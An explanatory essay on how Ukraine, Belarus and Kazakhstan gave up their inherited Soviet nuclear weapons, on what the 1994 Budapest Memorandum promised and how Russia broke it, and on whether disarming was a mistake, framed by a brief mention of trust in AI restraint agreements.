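# Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan's Soviet nuclear weapons, the Budapest Memorandum, and trust in AI restraint agreements

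## What nuclear weapons did the three states inherit, and how were they removed?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four countries. Russia had most of them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had several thousand between them. By the end of 1996, these three had sent every warhead to Russia. They also joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to have none. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain gave each of the three written security assurances, which were pledges to respect its security, with no commitment to defend it by force. Ukraine's assurances are in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. Russia broke them in 2014, when it seized Crimea, and again in 2022, when it launched a full invasion.

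States rarely give up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes they already have, a step known as nuclear rollback. Apart from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, only South Africa has given up finished weapons. The three states' disarmament therefore comes up when people ask what a state can expect in return for disarming. It also bears on whether states could rely on each other's promises in an AI restraint agreement, which would limit the development or use of advanced AI.

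### The arsenals

Strategic weapons are long-range and aimed at another power's homeland; tactical weapons are shorter-range and meant for the battlefield. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, the Harvard researcher Budjeryn (2022) estimates that the Soviet stock was some 29,000 weapons, more than two thirds of them in Russia. The strategic weapons in the other three states were as follows.

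| State | Long-range missiles | Warheads on them | Bombers | Cruise missiles for the bombers | Strategic warheads in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 (130 SS-19, 46 SS-24) | 1,240 | 44 | roughly 600 to 670 | about 1,900 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 | 1,040 | 40 | 370 | about 1,410 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25, mobile | 81 | none | none | 81 |

The ballistic missile figures are firm because the United States and the Soviet Union had declared their missiles to each other under START I, the arms reduction treaty of July 1991. Ukraine had 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, which makes 1,240 warheads. Sources differ mainly over the cruise missiles, which sat in storage bunkers. Budjeryn found totals for Ukraine running from 588 to more than 1,000. Pifer (2011), a former US diplomat who helped negotiate the Budapest Memorandum, gives the most exact count in *The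 Trilateral Process*. He cites a participant in a closed 2008 workshop who gave 672 cruise missiles and 1,272 ballistic missile warheads, a total of 1,944. (The 32 extra ballistic missile warheads were probably spares, since Pifer mentions spares in the same bunkers.) US officials in January 1994 spoke of 600 cruise missiles, which would make the total 1,840, and Deseret News printed 1,800 at the time. On any of these counts, Ukraine had more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined.

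Tactical weapons are harder to count. The usual figure for Ukraine is about 2,500, though some sources give as many as 4,000. For Belarus, Budjeryn gives "more than 100". A White House statement of November 1996, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus* (1996), gives more than 500 strategic and tactical warheads combined, which implies over 400 tactical ones. The same statement puts the total removed from the three states at over 6,000 warheads. This is consistent with the figures of 4,400 for Ukraine, 1,410 for Kazakhstan and 500 for Belarus, which add up to about 6,300, not counting any tactical weapons in Kazakhstan.

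### Who could fire them

A state can have missiles on its soil, and even guard them, without having operational control, which is the ability to order and carry out a launch. On 25 December 1991 the last Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Five days later the leaders of eleven former republics agreed in Minsk that Yeltsin would decide on any use of nuclear weapons "in agreement with" the heads of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. On paper, this gave the three states a veto over a launch but no ability to carry one out themselves.

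Ukraine's president may have had a real veto over launches. Pifer reports that, according to statements from Moscow and Kyiv, a launch from Ukraine needed orders from both Russian rocket forces headquarters and the Ukrainian president. One workshop participant remembered President Leonid Kravchuk holding up an envelope and saying the codes were inside. Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn write in the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* that operational control remained in Moscow. In both accounts, Kyiv could not launch a missile without Moscow. It is less certain that Kravchuk could have blocked a launch by Moscow, because public statements are weak evidence about launch codes.

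Physical custody of the weapons, however, passed to Ukraine. In April 1992 the Ukrainian defence ministry began to assert "administrative control" over the rocket forces, whose officers could swear loyalty to Ukraine, resign or move to Russia. By mid-1993 many units had taken the Ukrainian oath, including some that guarded warheads. US officials had assumed that Russian guards stood inside the bunkers with Ukrainians in an outer ring. In the autumn of 1993 they learned from an offhand conversation that the only Russian military personnel left in Ukraine belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Russian commanders, who had served beside these Ukrainian officers for years, seemed unworried, although they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

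There were also reports in 1993 that Ukraine was trying to gain control of the launch systems, a charge Russian officials made regularly. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical skill but considered the warnings overstated. Budjeryn and Bunn judge that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked in a relatively short time. At an NTI seminar on her later book, Budjeryn described what Ukraine held as at most "a nuclear option". Whether it could have become a working deterrent is a separate question. Ukraine's bargaining power rested on its ability to refuse to load the warheads onto the trains, which it certainly had.

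### From the tactical withdrawal to Massandra

The tactical weapons left first, and Ukraine had little say in how. According to a former Soviet commander whom Budjeryn interviewed, the army had been quietly moving them out of the Baltics, the Caucasus and Central Asia since the late 1980s. In the autumn of 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each said they would pull tactical weapons back to central storage, which gave Moscow political cover to continue. The Minsk agreement set a deadline of 1 July 1992 for removing Ukraine's. Kravchuk halted the shipments on 12 March, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons, and resumed them within about a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch. On a visit to Washington in early May he told reporters that about half had left, then said the next day that all had, apart from those of the Black Sea Fleet. Either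 his defence ministry had not kept him informed or the Russians had not told Ukraine. The Ukrainians did not forget that the withdrawal had also left open what Russia owed for the uranium inside those warheads.

Removing the strategic weapons required a treaty, and on 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol to START I. The four former Soviet states took on the Soviet Union's obligations under START I, and all but Russia undertook to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time". START I required only reductions, so the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan pledged in letters to Bush to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years. Russia's parliament then refused to let START I enter into force until all three had joined the NPT.

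Belarus and Kazakhstan gave little trouble after that. Belarus had declared at independence that it wanted to be free of nuclear weapons, and Budjeryn thinks nobody needed to coerce it. Its missiles were mobile, so Russia could take them home. Kazakhstan had made no such declaration, and President Nursultan Nazarbayev took the same position as Ukraine for some months in early 1992 before returning to non-nuclear status by May. START I helped, because Russia had to cut the 308 Soviet SS-18 launchers by half in any case, and Kazakhstan's 104 silos could supply two thirds of the cut.

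Ukraine had also declared a non-nuclear aim in 1990, four years after the Chornobyl reactor disaster. But it was quarrelling with Russia over the Black Sea Fleet, gas debts and Crimea, and in July 1993 the Russian parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the fleet's main port in Crimea, was a Russian city. Many deputies in the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, saw Russia as the chief threat to the country's independence. They insisted that Ukraine owned the weapons. Russian diplomats argued that an owner of nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. The deputies replied that Ukraine could hardly take on a duty to eliminate missiles and warheads it did not own. Ownership also supported Ukraine's claim for payment. Budjeryn does not read any of this as an attempt to keep a nuclear deterrent. Similarly, in the IAEA's *Communication of 7 June 1996 Received from the Permanent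 Mission of Ukraine* (1996), President Leonid Kuchma, Kravchuk's successor, calls the weapons an asset that was to compensate Ukraine for what the arms race had cost it.

In September 1993, at Massandra in Crimea, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START I and receive reactor fuel for the uranium in them. Ukraine would also sell Russia its share of the Black Sea Fleet in exchange for cancelling $2.5 billion in energy debt. The deal collapsed almost at once. Kravchuk's critics said he had given up too much for too little, and the Russians accused Ukraine of altering the text. Kravchuk's adviser Anton Buteyko had reportedly struck out the word "all" before "nuclear weapons", and officials of the two countries still dispute whether he did so before or after the negotiators initialled the document. In November the Rada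 ratified START I, but on the conditions that Ukraine would eliminate only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads, and would not hurry to join the NPT.

### The exchange of January 1994

The US government had been content to leave the bargaining to Russia and Ukraine, but after the Massandra summit it stepped in as broker. On 14 January 1994 Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine confirmed that it would give up every warhead, and in return it would receive security assurances, American money for dismantling, and compensation in kind for the uranium in the warheads.

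Russia would pay Ukraine for its strategic warheads in reactor fuel. A processing plant can blend the highly enriched uranium in a warhead down into the low-enriched uranium that power reactors burn. Russia had already agreed in February 1993 to sell the United States the low-enriched uranium made from 500 tonnes of warhead uranium. Ukraine would receive finished fuel matching the uranium in its warheads, less the cost of blending and manufacture. Deseret News reported that Ukraine could receive $1 billion.

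The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) set out a first stage of ten months, ending in mid-November 1994:

- Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads to Russia, and would take the warheads off all 46 of its SS-24s, the newest missiles it had.
- Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukrainian observers would monitor the dismantling of the warheads.
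- The United States would advance Russia $60 million, to be deducted from what it would later owe for Russian uranium.

At that rate, Ukraine received half a ton of reactor fuel for each warhead. Two hundred warheads were only about a tenth of the arsenal, so if Russia had taken them and then stopped supplying fuel, Ukraine would still have had some 1,700 to withhold. Russia would have lost at most 100 tons of fuel if Ukraine had stopped. In February the two governments agreed on monthly schedules, which further reduced the amount either side could lose at any one time. Russia received the first 60 warheads, about 3 per cent of Ukraine's strategic warheads, in March, a few weeks before the fuel began to arrive. Ukraine complained about the delay, then confirmed in April that deliveries had begun.

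Russia's atomic energy ministry needed the American advance because it was short of money and had to make and ship the fuel before it earned anything from the uranium. An official at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994) called the arrangement "the three-corner deal". The United States risked little, since it was paying early for uranium it had already agreed to buy.

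Taking warheads off missiles was a useful partial step. Detached warheads could not be launched, but they could still be in the country. Ukraine had already removed 120 from its SS-19s, and its SS-24s carried another 460, for a total of 580. Only 200 had to leave Ukraine in the first stage. If Ukraine had done only the minimum, it would have ended that stage with about 380 detached warheads in its own bunkers. When a reporter asked how hard it would be to put such warheads back, an official had no firm answer.

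The presidents left two terms out of the published text and put them in private letters. Kravchuk promised that all the warheads would be gone by 1 June 1996, a date he preferred to keep from his parliament. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical weapons removed in 1992, which he did not want other former republics to hear about. The two governments later agreed that this would be a debt write-off of $400 million to $520 million. In May 1996 a dispute over the write-off threatened to delay the removal of the last warheads, but the two sides settled it. Ukraine could still press for payment because it still had warheads to withhold. The security assurances could not be exchanged for warheads in stages. They were due in full once Ukraine had joined the NPT and START I was in force, and they would be tested after the last warheads had left.

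### Joining the NPT

After the Trilateral Statement, the Rada ratified START I again on 3 February 1994, this time without the conditions, by 260 votes to 3. Belarus had joined the NPT in 1993, and Kazakhstan joined in February 1994. The Rada approved Ukraine's accession only in November, by 301 votes to 8, in a resolution that again declared Ukraine the owner of nuclear weapons. The Russian foreign ministry refused to accept this. American diplomats proposed that Ukraine attach a diplomatic note stating that it joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the negotiators agreed on the wording a few hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December. There Ukraine handed over its accession document, the four leaders signed the Budapest Memorandum, and START I entered into force.

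Ukraine's duty to disarm came mainly from the Lisbon Protocol, which was part of a binding treaty, and from the Trilateral Statement, a political commitment that set the terms and started the rail shipments of warheads to Russia nine months before Budapest. The Budapest Memorandum, though often described as the agreement by which Ukraine disarmed, only takes note of Ukraine's commitment to eliminate its weapons. As Pifer points out in CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, the Trilateral Statement had already contained the memorandum's assurances almost word for word.

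### What the American money bought

The US paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress created it in late 1991 with $400 million from the defense budget. The White House's *Safe, Secure Dismantlement (SSD) Initiatives with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine* (1993) reports that by April 1993 the administration had notified Congress of only about $40 million in proposed spending for all four states. The Trilateral Statement raised the figure to nearly $800 million for the four, with at least $175 million for Ukraine. By the end of April 1996, the sum notified for Ukraine alone was almost $400 million, according to a White House fact sheet in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994). The Pentagon's *DoD News Briefing* (1997) announced another $47 million for the remaining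 delivery vehicles and silos.

In Ukraine the programme helped dismantle the missile complexes and bombers and move the warheads to Russia. It also paid for protecting and accounting for nuclear material at civilian sites, and for housing for rocket officers who had lost their jobs. In the late 1990s Russia bought some of the SS-19s and bombers, usually by reducing Ukraine's debt. Ukraine destroyed its last SS-24 silo in October 2001. Belarus received equipment for responding to nuclear accidents and a communications link for treaty notifications.

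In Kazakhstan the programme also removed highly enriched uranium that had never been in the missile force. The uranium was stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* records that a 1994 operation called Project Sapphire removed 1,322 pounds (about 600 kilograms) of it. This uranium went to the United States rather than Russia. Most of the people involved knew only their own part of the operation, according to The Astana Times' *Secret Kazakh-US Mission to Secure Nuclear Materials Celebrates 20th Anniversary*, and the two governments kept it secret until the cargo had landed.

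### The last warheads

Kazakhstan was the first of the three states to finish removing its warheads. The last ones left on 24 April 1995, according to a Kazakh anniversary article in The Diplomat (2015) and a report from that week, the Jamestown Foundation's *Last Warhead Leaves Kazakhstan* (1995), which cites the Russian army newspaper.

Ukraine was the second of the three states to complete the removal. The last two trains left on 31 May 1996, one day before the private deadline, and Kuchma declared the removal complete on 1 June. Yeltsin issued his own statement the next day, and Russia circulated it in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 June 1996* (1996).

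Belarus was the last of the three to have its nuclear weapons removed, in November 1996. The Acronym Institute's reprint dates the White House statement announcing the removal of its warheads and missiles to 24 November, while the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Belarus (2016) gives 26 November. The White House statement refers to the removals from Kazakhstan and Ukraine as already complete, although some accounts put Belarus first, perhaps because it was the first of the three to join the NPT.

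## What did the Budapest Memorandum promise, and what happened when Russia broke it?

The official text of the Budapest Memorandum, the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), has a short preamble and six numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Promise | Who makes it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia, US, Britain | Helsinki Final Act |
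| 2 | Refrain from threatening or using force against Ukraine's territory or independence, and never use weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter | Russia, US, Britain | UN Charter |
| 3 | Refrain from economic coercion meant to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests | Russia, US, Britain | Helsinki Final Act |
| 4 | Seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it faces aggression, or a threat of aggression, involving nuclear weapons | Russia, US, Britain | Promise to all non-nuclear NPT members |
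| 5 | Use no nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear NPT member, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-weapon state | Russia, US, Britain | Promise to all non-nuclear NPT members |
| 6 | Consult if a question arises about these commitments | All four, including Ukraine | New |

In each of the first five paragraphs, the three powers "reaffirm" something they had already promised elsewhere. In an interview with Giacomo (2022), *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn called these clauses "basically copy-pasted". The Americans did this deliberately. According to Pifer, James Baker, secretary of state under Bush, feared that promises to Ukraine would prompt many requests from other former Soviet states. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, pointed out that Ukraine would automatically get the promise not to use nuclear weapons once it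 joined the NPT. He later suggested adding commitments from the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration on European security. Baker agreed because none of these commitments was new. The Americans brought in Britain because, like the United States and Russia, it was a depositary of the NPT, meaning that it kept the treaty's official documents.

The promises Russia made in the Budapest Memorandum were old ones, but they still had some value to Ukraine because Russia repeated them to it by name. Soldatenko (2025), in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, notes that this was the first time Russia recognised Ukraine's 1991 borders, including Crimea, without qualification. Russia's parliament had claimed Sevastopol only seventeen months earlier.

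Paragraph 4's promise to go to the Security Council does not cover a conventional invasion, although it is easy to misread as covering any attack on Ukraine. Russia can also veto any resolution the Council considers. That leaves the consultations in paragraph 6 as the only procedure for a dispute, and they have no deadline, no arbiter and no penalty for staying away. Kyiv still valued the consultation clause, which the Trilateral Statement had lacked. Ukraine had wanted much more. Under a draft treaty that Soldatenko quotes, consultations would have aimed at helping Ukraine remove the threat and at sanctions against the state responsible.

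Russia, the United States and Britain signed parallel memoranda with Belarus and Kazakhstan on the same day. The United Nations' *Memorandum of Security Assurances in connection with the Republic of Belarus Accession* (1994) has the same six paragraphs as Ukraine's, with the country's name changed. France and China gave Ukraine separate assurances, so it had written assurances from all five permanent members of the Security Council.

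### "Assurances" and "guarantees"

The memorandum's English title uses the term "security assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use "security guarantees". All three versions are equally valid. American officials insisted on "assurances" because to them a guarantee meant the kind of commitment NATO allies had, which could mean going to war.

US officials also tried to make the weaker meaning apply in Russian and Ukrainian. In January 1994, the delegations were in Moscow checking that the English, Russian and Ukrainian versions of the Trilateral Statement matched. The US officials stated for the negotiating record that wherever "guarantee" appeared in the Russian or Ukrainian text, it meant the same as the English word "assurance". The Russian and Ukrainian delegations confirmed this. "We wanted nothing to suggest that there would be a military commitment," Pifer told Averre (2026),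 in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*.

In his history of the talks, Pifer explains that "guarantee" and "assurance" both translate as "guarantee" in Russian and Ukrainian. Soldatenko disagrees because each language has its own word for an assurance (*zavereniya* in Russian, *zapevnennya* in Ukrainian), so the negotiators could have put the weaker word in the Budapest title but did not. The statement on the record also concerned the earlier document, although its assurances were nearly the same. American officials did not always distinguish the two terms either. When reporters asked whether the United States now insured Ukraine's borders, Secretary of State Warren Christopher used "guarantees" and "assurance" in the same sentence.

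However, the disputed word appears only in the title. The six paragraphs contain no promise to defend Ukraine in any of the three languages, and even the strongest reading of "guarantees" doesn't add one. The word "guarantees" probably mattered most in Kyiv, where the government had to get the deal through the Rada.

### Is it legally binding?

Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need Senate approval. When the Ukrainian diplomat Borys Tarasyuk proposed one in July 1993, US officials objected strongly. State Department lawyers later reviewed the wording to keep the commitments political. So in the English text, the three powers reaffirm an "obligation" only in paragraph 2, on the use of force, which the UN Charter already forbade. The other four paragraphs use the softer word "commitment". The Russian and Ukrainian versions use the word for "obligation"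 in all five.

Since 2014 Russia has maintained that the memorandum "is not an international treaty", although it has acknowledged that the document was part of a package of political agreements that impose obligations. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions breached paragraph 3 of its own memorandum, the US government similarly replied that the document was not legally binding. Many scholars agree, including Andreas Umland and Budjeryn, whose summary in E-International Relations' *Signed, Sealed and Irrelevant* describes a set of high-level political commitments that nobody ratified as a treaty.

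Soldatenko, a Ukrainian lawyer, makes the best case that the memorandum is legally binding. He thinks the negotiators left its legal status vague on purpose. The Rada had made joining the NPT conditional on an "international legal document" with guarantees, but the nuclear powers did not want to sign anything clearly binding. In the Ukrainian version the memorandum "enters into force" on signature, which is treaty language, whereas in the English version it becomes "applicable". He also cites a July 1994 judgment by the International Court of Justice, five months before Budapest. The court held that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain bound both states because they listed commitments, whatever the two governments had intended.

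States are supposed to register their treaties with the UN. Ukraine registered the memorandum on 2 October 2014, almost twenty years after the signing and about six months after Russia annexed Crimea. Belarus had registered its memorandum in September 2012. Soldatenko accepts that registration cannot make a document binding, and that Ukraine did it to strengthen its case. He gives some weight to the United States and Britain not objecting publicly, and to their referring to the signatories' "obligations" in a 2014 joint statement with Ukraine. Ukraine's own government does not always use treaty language. In a statement for the anniversary on 5 December 2026, which Ukrinform's *МЗС* (2026) reports, the foreign ministry spoke of the "political commitments" of leading states and their leaders' assurances.

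The evidence of what the Americans intended seems stronger than the arguments from wording, but a court could reasonably rule either way on whether the memorandum is a treaty. The answer hardly matters for the invasion, since the UN Charter's ban on force binds Russia regardless. It matters more for the duty to consult, which exists only in the memorandum.

### What the negotiators expected

The Ukrainians asked how the United States would respond to a Russian breach. Pifer told Averre that the Americans had ruled out sending the 82nd Airborne, the US Army's rapid-reaction paratroopers, "but we said we will do things." The two sides never discussed what those things would be.

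Pifer explains that the Americans were dealing with Yeltsin, who despite his flaws accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its 1991 borders. Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, gives a similar account. He says he did not doubt Yeltsin's friendliness, saw the Western powers as models of credibility, and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. He told Averre that Ukraine had to rely on "faith in established rules" because it could not be certain.

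Kuchma and Pifer both trusted a particular Russian president, Yeltsin, who left office five years after the memorandum was signed. But their accounts make the danger sound more remote than it was, and Kuchma is also defending his own decision to sign. Budjeryn's *The Breach* finds from archival records that Russian attempts to revise the border were the gravest single concern of Ukraine's leaders when they gave up the arsenal. Strobe Talbott, who became Clinton's deputy secretary of state, had said in 1992 that no state needed guarantees against Russia more than Ukraine did. Kuchma and Pifer may well not have predicted an invasion on the scale of 2022, but Ukraine had asked repeatedly for protection against this kind of threat.

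Ukraine got a weak promise mainly because the United States and Britain were not prepared to give a stronger one, so foresight might not have helped it much. Pifer writes in CISAC's article that if Ukrainians had known what was coming, they would almost certainly have demanded firmer guarantees, and the talks would then have reached an impasse.

### From Crimea to the full invasion

The memorandum attracted little attention for most of the next twenty years. Budjeryn writes in EPIK's *Promises undelivered* (2026) that even the signing went largely unnoticed outside Ukraine and the circle of negotiators. In 2003 Russia and Ukraine quarrelled over Tuzla, a small island near Crimea. Soldatenko credits the consultation clause with helping to settle the dispute, though according to other accounts, Ukraine decided not to invoke the memorandum. In 2009 Russia and the United States jointly confirmed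 that the assurances would outlast START I, which was about to expire.

In February 2014 mass protests in Kyiv brought down Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's Russian-backed president, and Russian troops began seizing airports and other key sites in Crimea. Ukraine called for consultations. The US and British foreign ministers, John Kerry and William Hague, came to a meeting of the signatories in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in Paris that day but did not attend. Later that month Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, then annexed the peninsula after a referendum held under its troops' control. The UN General Assembly backed Ukraine's territorial integrity by a large majority but could not enforce its vote.

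Russia then armed, funded and directed militias in eastern Ukraine and covertly sent its own soldiers to fight beside them, according to Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025). The war had killed 13,000 people by early 2020. Ukraine asked for consultations again in November 2018, after the Russian coast guard fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait and captured them.

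On 19 February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the signatories, and would now try a fourth time. Russia launched its full invasion five days later.

Russia plainly broke paragraphs 1 and 2 by seizing Ukrainian territory, and it broke paragraph 6 by refusing to consult. It has not used nuclear weapons, so it has kept the core promise of paragraph 5. It is less clear whether paragraph 4 has applied. Ukraine's foreign ministry accuses Russia of nuclear blackmail, and if that amounts to a threat of nuclear aggression, the signatories, including Russia, were obliged to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council.

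### Russia's justifications

On 4 March 2014 Putin said that Ukraine had undergone a revolution, that a new state was emerging from it, and that Russia had signed no binding documents with this state. But a revolution does not turn a country into a new state. Russia had made its promises to Ukraine, and the memorandum has no clause that ends them when a government falls. By Putin's reasoning, the new state would not have inherited Ukraine's NPT membership either, yet Russia has never suggested that Ukraine was free to build nuclear weapons.

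Russian officials also called the change of government an American-backed coup meant to bring Ukraine into NATO and complete Russia's encirclement. They suggested that Washington had broken the memorandum first. Even if it had, paragraph 6 gave Russia a forum for its complaint, which Lavrov declined to use. An American breach would not have released Russia from its promises to Ukraine. Paragraph 1 also has no exception for a neighbour's security interests.

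A third argument was that Russia had never agreed to force the people of Crimea to stay in Ukraine. But Russia had agreed to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to use force, and its troops took control of Crimea before anyone there voted.

In early 2016 Lavrov went further and denied any violation, claiming that the memorandum's only obligation was not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Paragraph 1 of the memorandum shows that this is false.

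In February 2022 Putin invoked self-defence under the UN Charter, an exception that paragraph 2 of the memorandum allows. But the Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack, and Ukraine had not attacked Russia. Putin based this claim partly on defending Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of Ukraine that he had recognised as independent states three days earlier. That recognition itself broke the promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

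Moscow evidently values binding promises when it receives them. Shortly before the full-scale invasion, it published two draft treaties under which the United States and NATO would take on legally binding obligations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The Budapest Memo holds keys to ending the Ukraine war*.

### Did the United States and Britain keep their promises?

The United States and Britain kept to almost all of the memorandum's literal terms. Neither attacked Ukraine or disputed its borders, and both attended the talks in Paris. Budjeryn and Bunn, in the Belfer Center paper, also count the referral of Crimea to the Security Council as fulfilling the memorandum. That referral was more than the text strictly required, because paragraph 4 requires going to the Council only over nuclear aggression.

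It is unclear whether the United States and Britain kept to paragraph 6, under which all four states "will consult". Zelenskyy says that Ukraine's calls for consultations before and after the 2022 invasion went unanswered. If so, the United States and Britain also fell short of that paragraph, though a meeting without Russia would probably have achieved little.

It is harder to judge whether the United States and Britain kept to the spirit of the memorandum. Tarasyuk and Pifer, who negotiated on opposite sides, agreed at a conference in 2019 that it obliged the United States to take a keen interest in Ukraine's security. Both thought that the United States and European countries should have done more, both before and after 2014. The United States and Britain responded to the seizure of Crimea and the war in the east with sanctions on Russia, and with training, money and supplies for Ukraine's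 forces. But the United States left the negotiations over eastern Ukraine to France and Germany. Budjeryn told Giacomo that she could not understand why Washington and London never presented their aid as fulfilling what they had signed in 1994.

American aid grew after the full invasion. Budjeryn put military assistance at over $2 billion in April 2022. Between the invasion and December 2024, the United States provided well over $100 billion in military and financial assistance. Pifer thinks this was consistent with what he and his colleagues had told the Ukrainians, but that the US should have given more. Given the figures up to that point, it's hard to argue that the US had ignored the spirit of the memorandum, at least after 2022.

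President Donald Trump greatly reduced American aid after returning to office in January 2025 (Katz, *How Will Russians View Trump in Hindsight?*, 2026). McFaul considers Trump's admiration for Putin damaging to American interests (*Trump's Capitulation to Putin Is Undermining U.S. National Security*, 2026). Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to disarm. On the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, he wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word and had "every right to expect the rest of us to keep ours" (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026). But Ukraine cannot say it is owed a particular sum or weapon, because American officials promised action in 1994 but did not specify what kind, how much or for how long.

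## Was giving up the weapons a mistake?

### The argument for a Ukrainian deterrent

In the summer of 1993, while Ukraine's parliament was still debating what to do with the warheads, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent in *Foreign Affairs*. Alexei Hoffman, a graduate student at Georgetown University, quotes the core of Mearsheimer's argument in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* (2026). Mearsheimer wrote that conventional weapons would not be enough to defend Ukraine against a nuclear-armed Russia, and that no country, not even the United States, would give it "a meaningful security guarantee." If both claims were true, only its own nuclear weapons could protect Ukraine. He also predicted disputes over the Black Sea Fleet and Crimea.

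Mearsheimer was right about the guarantee, which Washington refused within months, and about Crimea. His claim about conventional weapons has held up less well. Ukraine has fought the full invasion for almost five years without nuclear weapons, although it has lost territory and depended heavily on foreign arms. His claims also don't show that Ukraine could have obtained a deterrent. It would have had to turn the inherited warheads into a force it could launch and maintain, and survive the years this took. Most of the later debate is about whether it could have.

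The argument for keeping the weapons came back after Russia seized Crimea. On the memorandum's twenty-fifth anniversary, Ukrainian newspapers called it the greatest "treason" in the country's history, according to Budjeryn and Bunn's paper for the Belfer Center. An opinion piece in E-International Relations claims that Ukraine would now be "a much-feared nuclear power" if it had kept a fraction of the weapons and made them operational. Persuasion's *When the West Defanged Ukraine* calls the assumptions behind the memorandum dangerously credulous.

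Putin plausibly would not have sent his army towards Kyiv if Ukraine had been able to destroy Moscow. But nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Russia has them, and Ukrainian troops still entered its Kursk region in 2024. The seizure of Crimea would have been harder to deter than the advance on Kyiv. Russia took the peninsula within weeks and with little shooting, so a Ukrainian president would have had to threaten nuclear war over territory that was already lost.

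### What keeping them would have taken

Pifer, Budjeryn and Bunn all reply that critics of disarmament imagine one change to the 1990s and assume everything else would have stayed the same.

Their first objection is technical. In his article for CISAC, Pifer writes that experts believed Soviet warheads had a fairly short shelf life, and that most of the plants that built and serviced them were in Russia. Ukraine also lacked the nuclear fuel cycle needed for an independent programme, according to NTI's *Dr. Mariana Budjeryn on the Collapse of the USSR*. Its long-range missiles were built to reach the United States, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the shorter-range missiles that would have suited a war with Russia. The location of the plants and the terms of the treaty are matters of record, but the shelf life is an estimate.

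None of this made a Ukrainian deterrent impossible, since Ukraine had the skills to develop what it lacked. The obstacle was more likely money. Pifer reports that Ukrainian officials briefly studied what it would take to keep some strategic weapons and concluded that the country could not afford the plants it would need. This is probably the best piece of evidence in the debate, because it comes from the people who would have had to find the money, and they reached their view before Russia invaded in 2014. But Pifer gives no figure, and a government that wanted to disarm may not have looked very hard for a cheaper way.

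This is why Budjeryn describes what Ukraine gave up as a nuclear option rather than a working deterrent. On her account, Ukraine could have built a deterrent only by spending scarce money during an economic crisis. The fair comparison is therefore between what Ukraine got in 1994 and a chance of having a usable force some years later. Critics who count the loss as 1,900 warheads overstate it, though the option was still valuable.

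The second objection is that keeping the weapons would have isolated Ukraine, and the evidence for this is good, at least for the 1990s. Budjeryn and Bunn write that the United States and Europe made clear that they would treat a Ukrainian bid for control of the weapons as a violation of the NPT. Strictly, Ukraine could not violate a treaty it had not joined, but it had committed to joining in the Lisbon Protocol. Ukraine would have lost loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and military cooperation with NATO. Pifer adds that it would also have lost the partnership agreements it signed with the European Union in 1994 and NATO in 1997, and Western help with closing the Chornobyl plant.

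It is less clear how long the isolation would have lasted. After about three years, the United States lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed on India and Pakistan for their 1998 nuclear tests. But Ukraine was much less able to wait out isolation, since its economy was shrinking and it owed Russia for gas.

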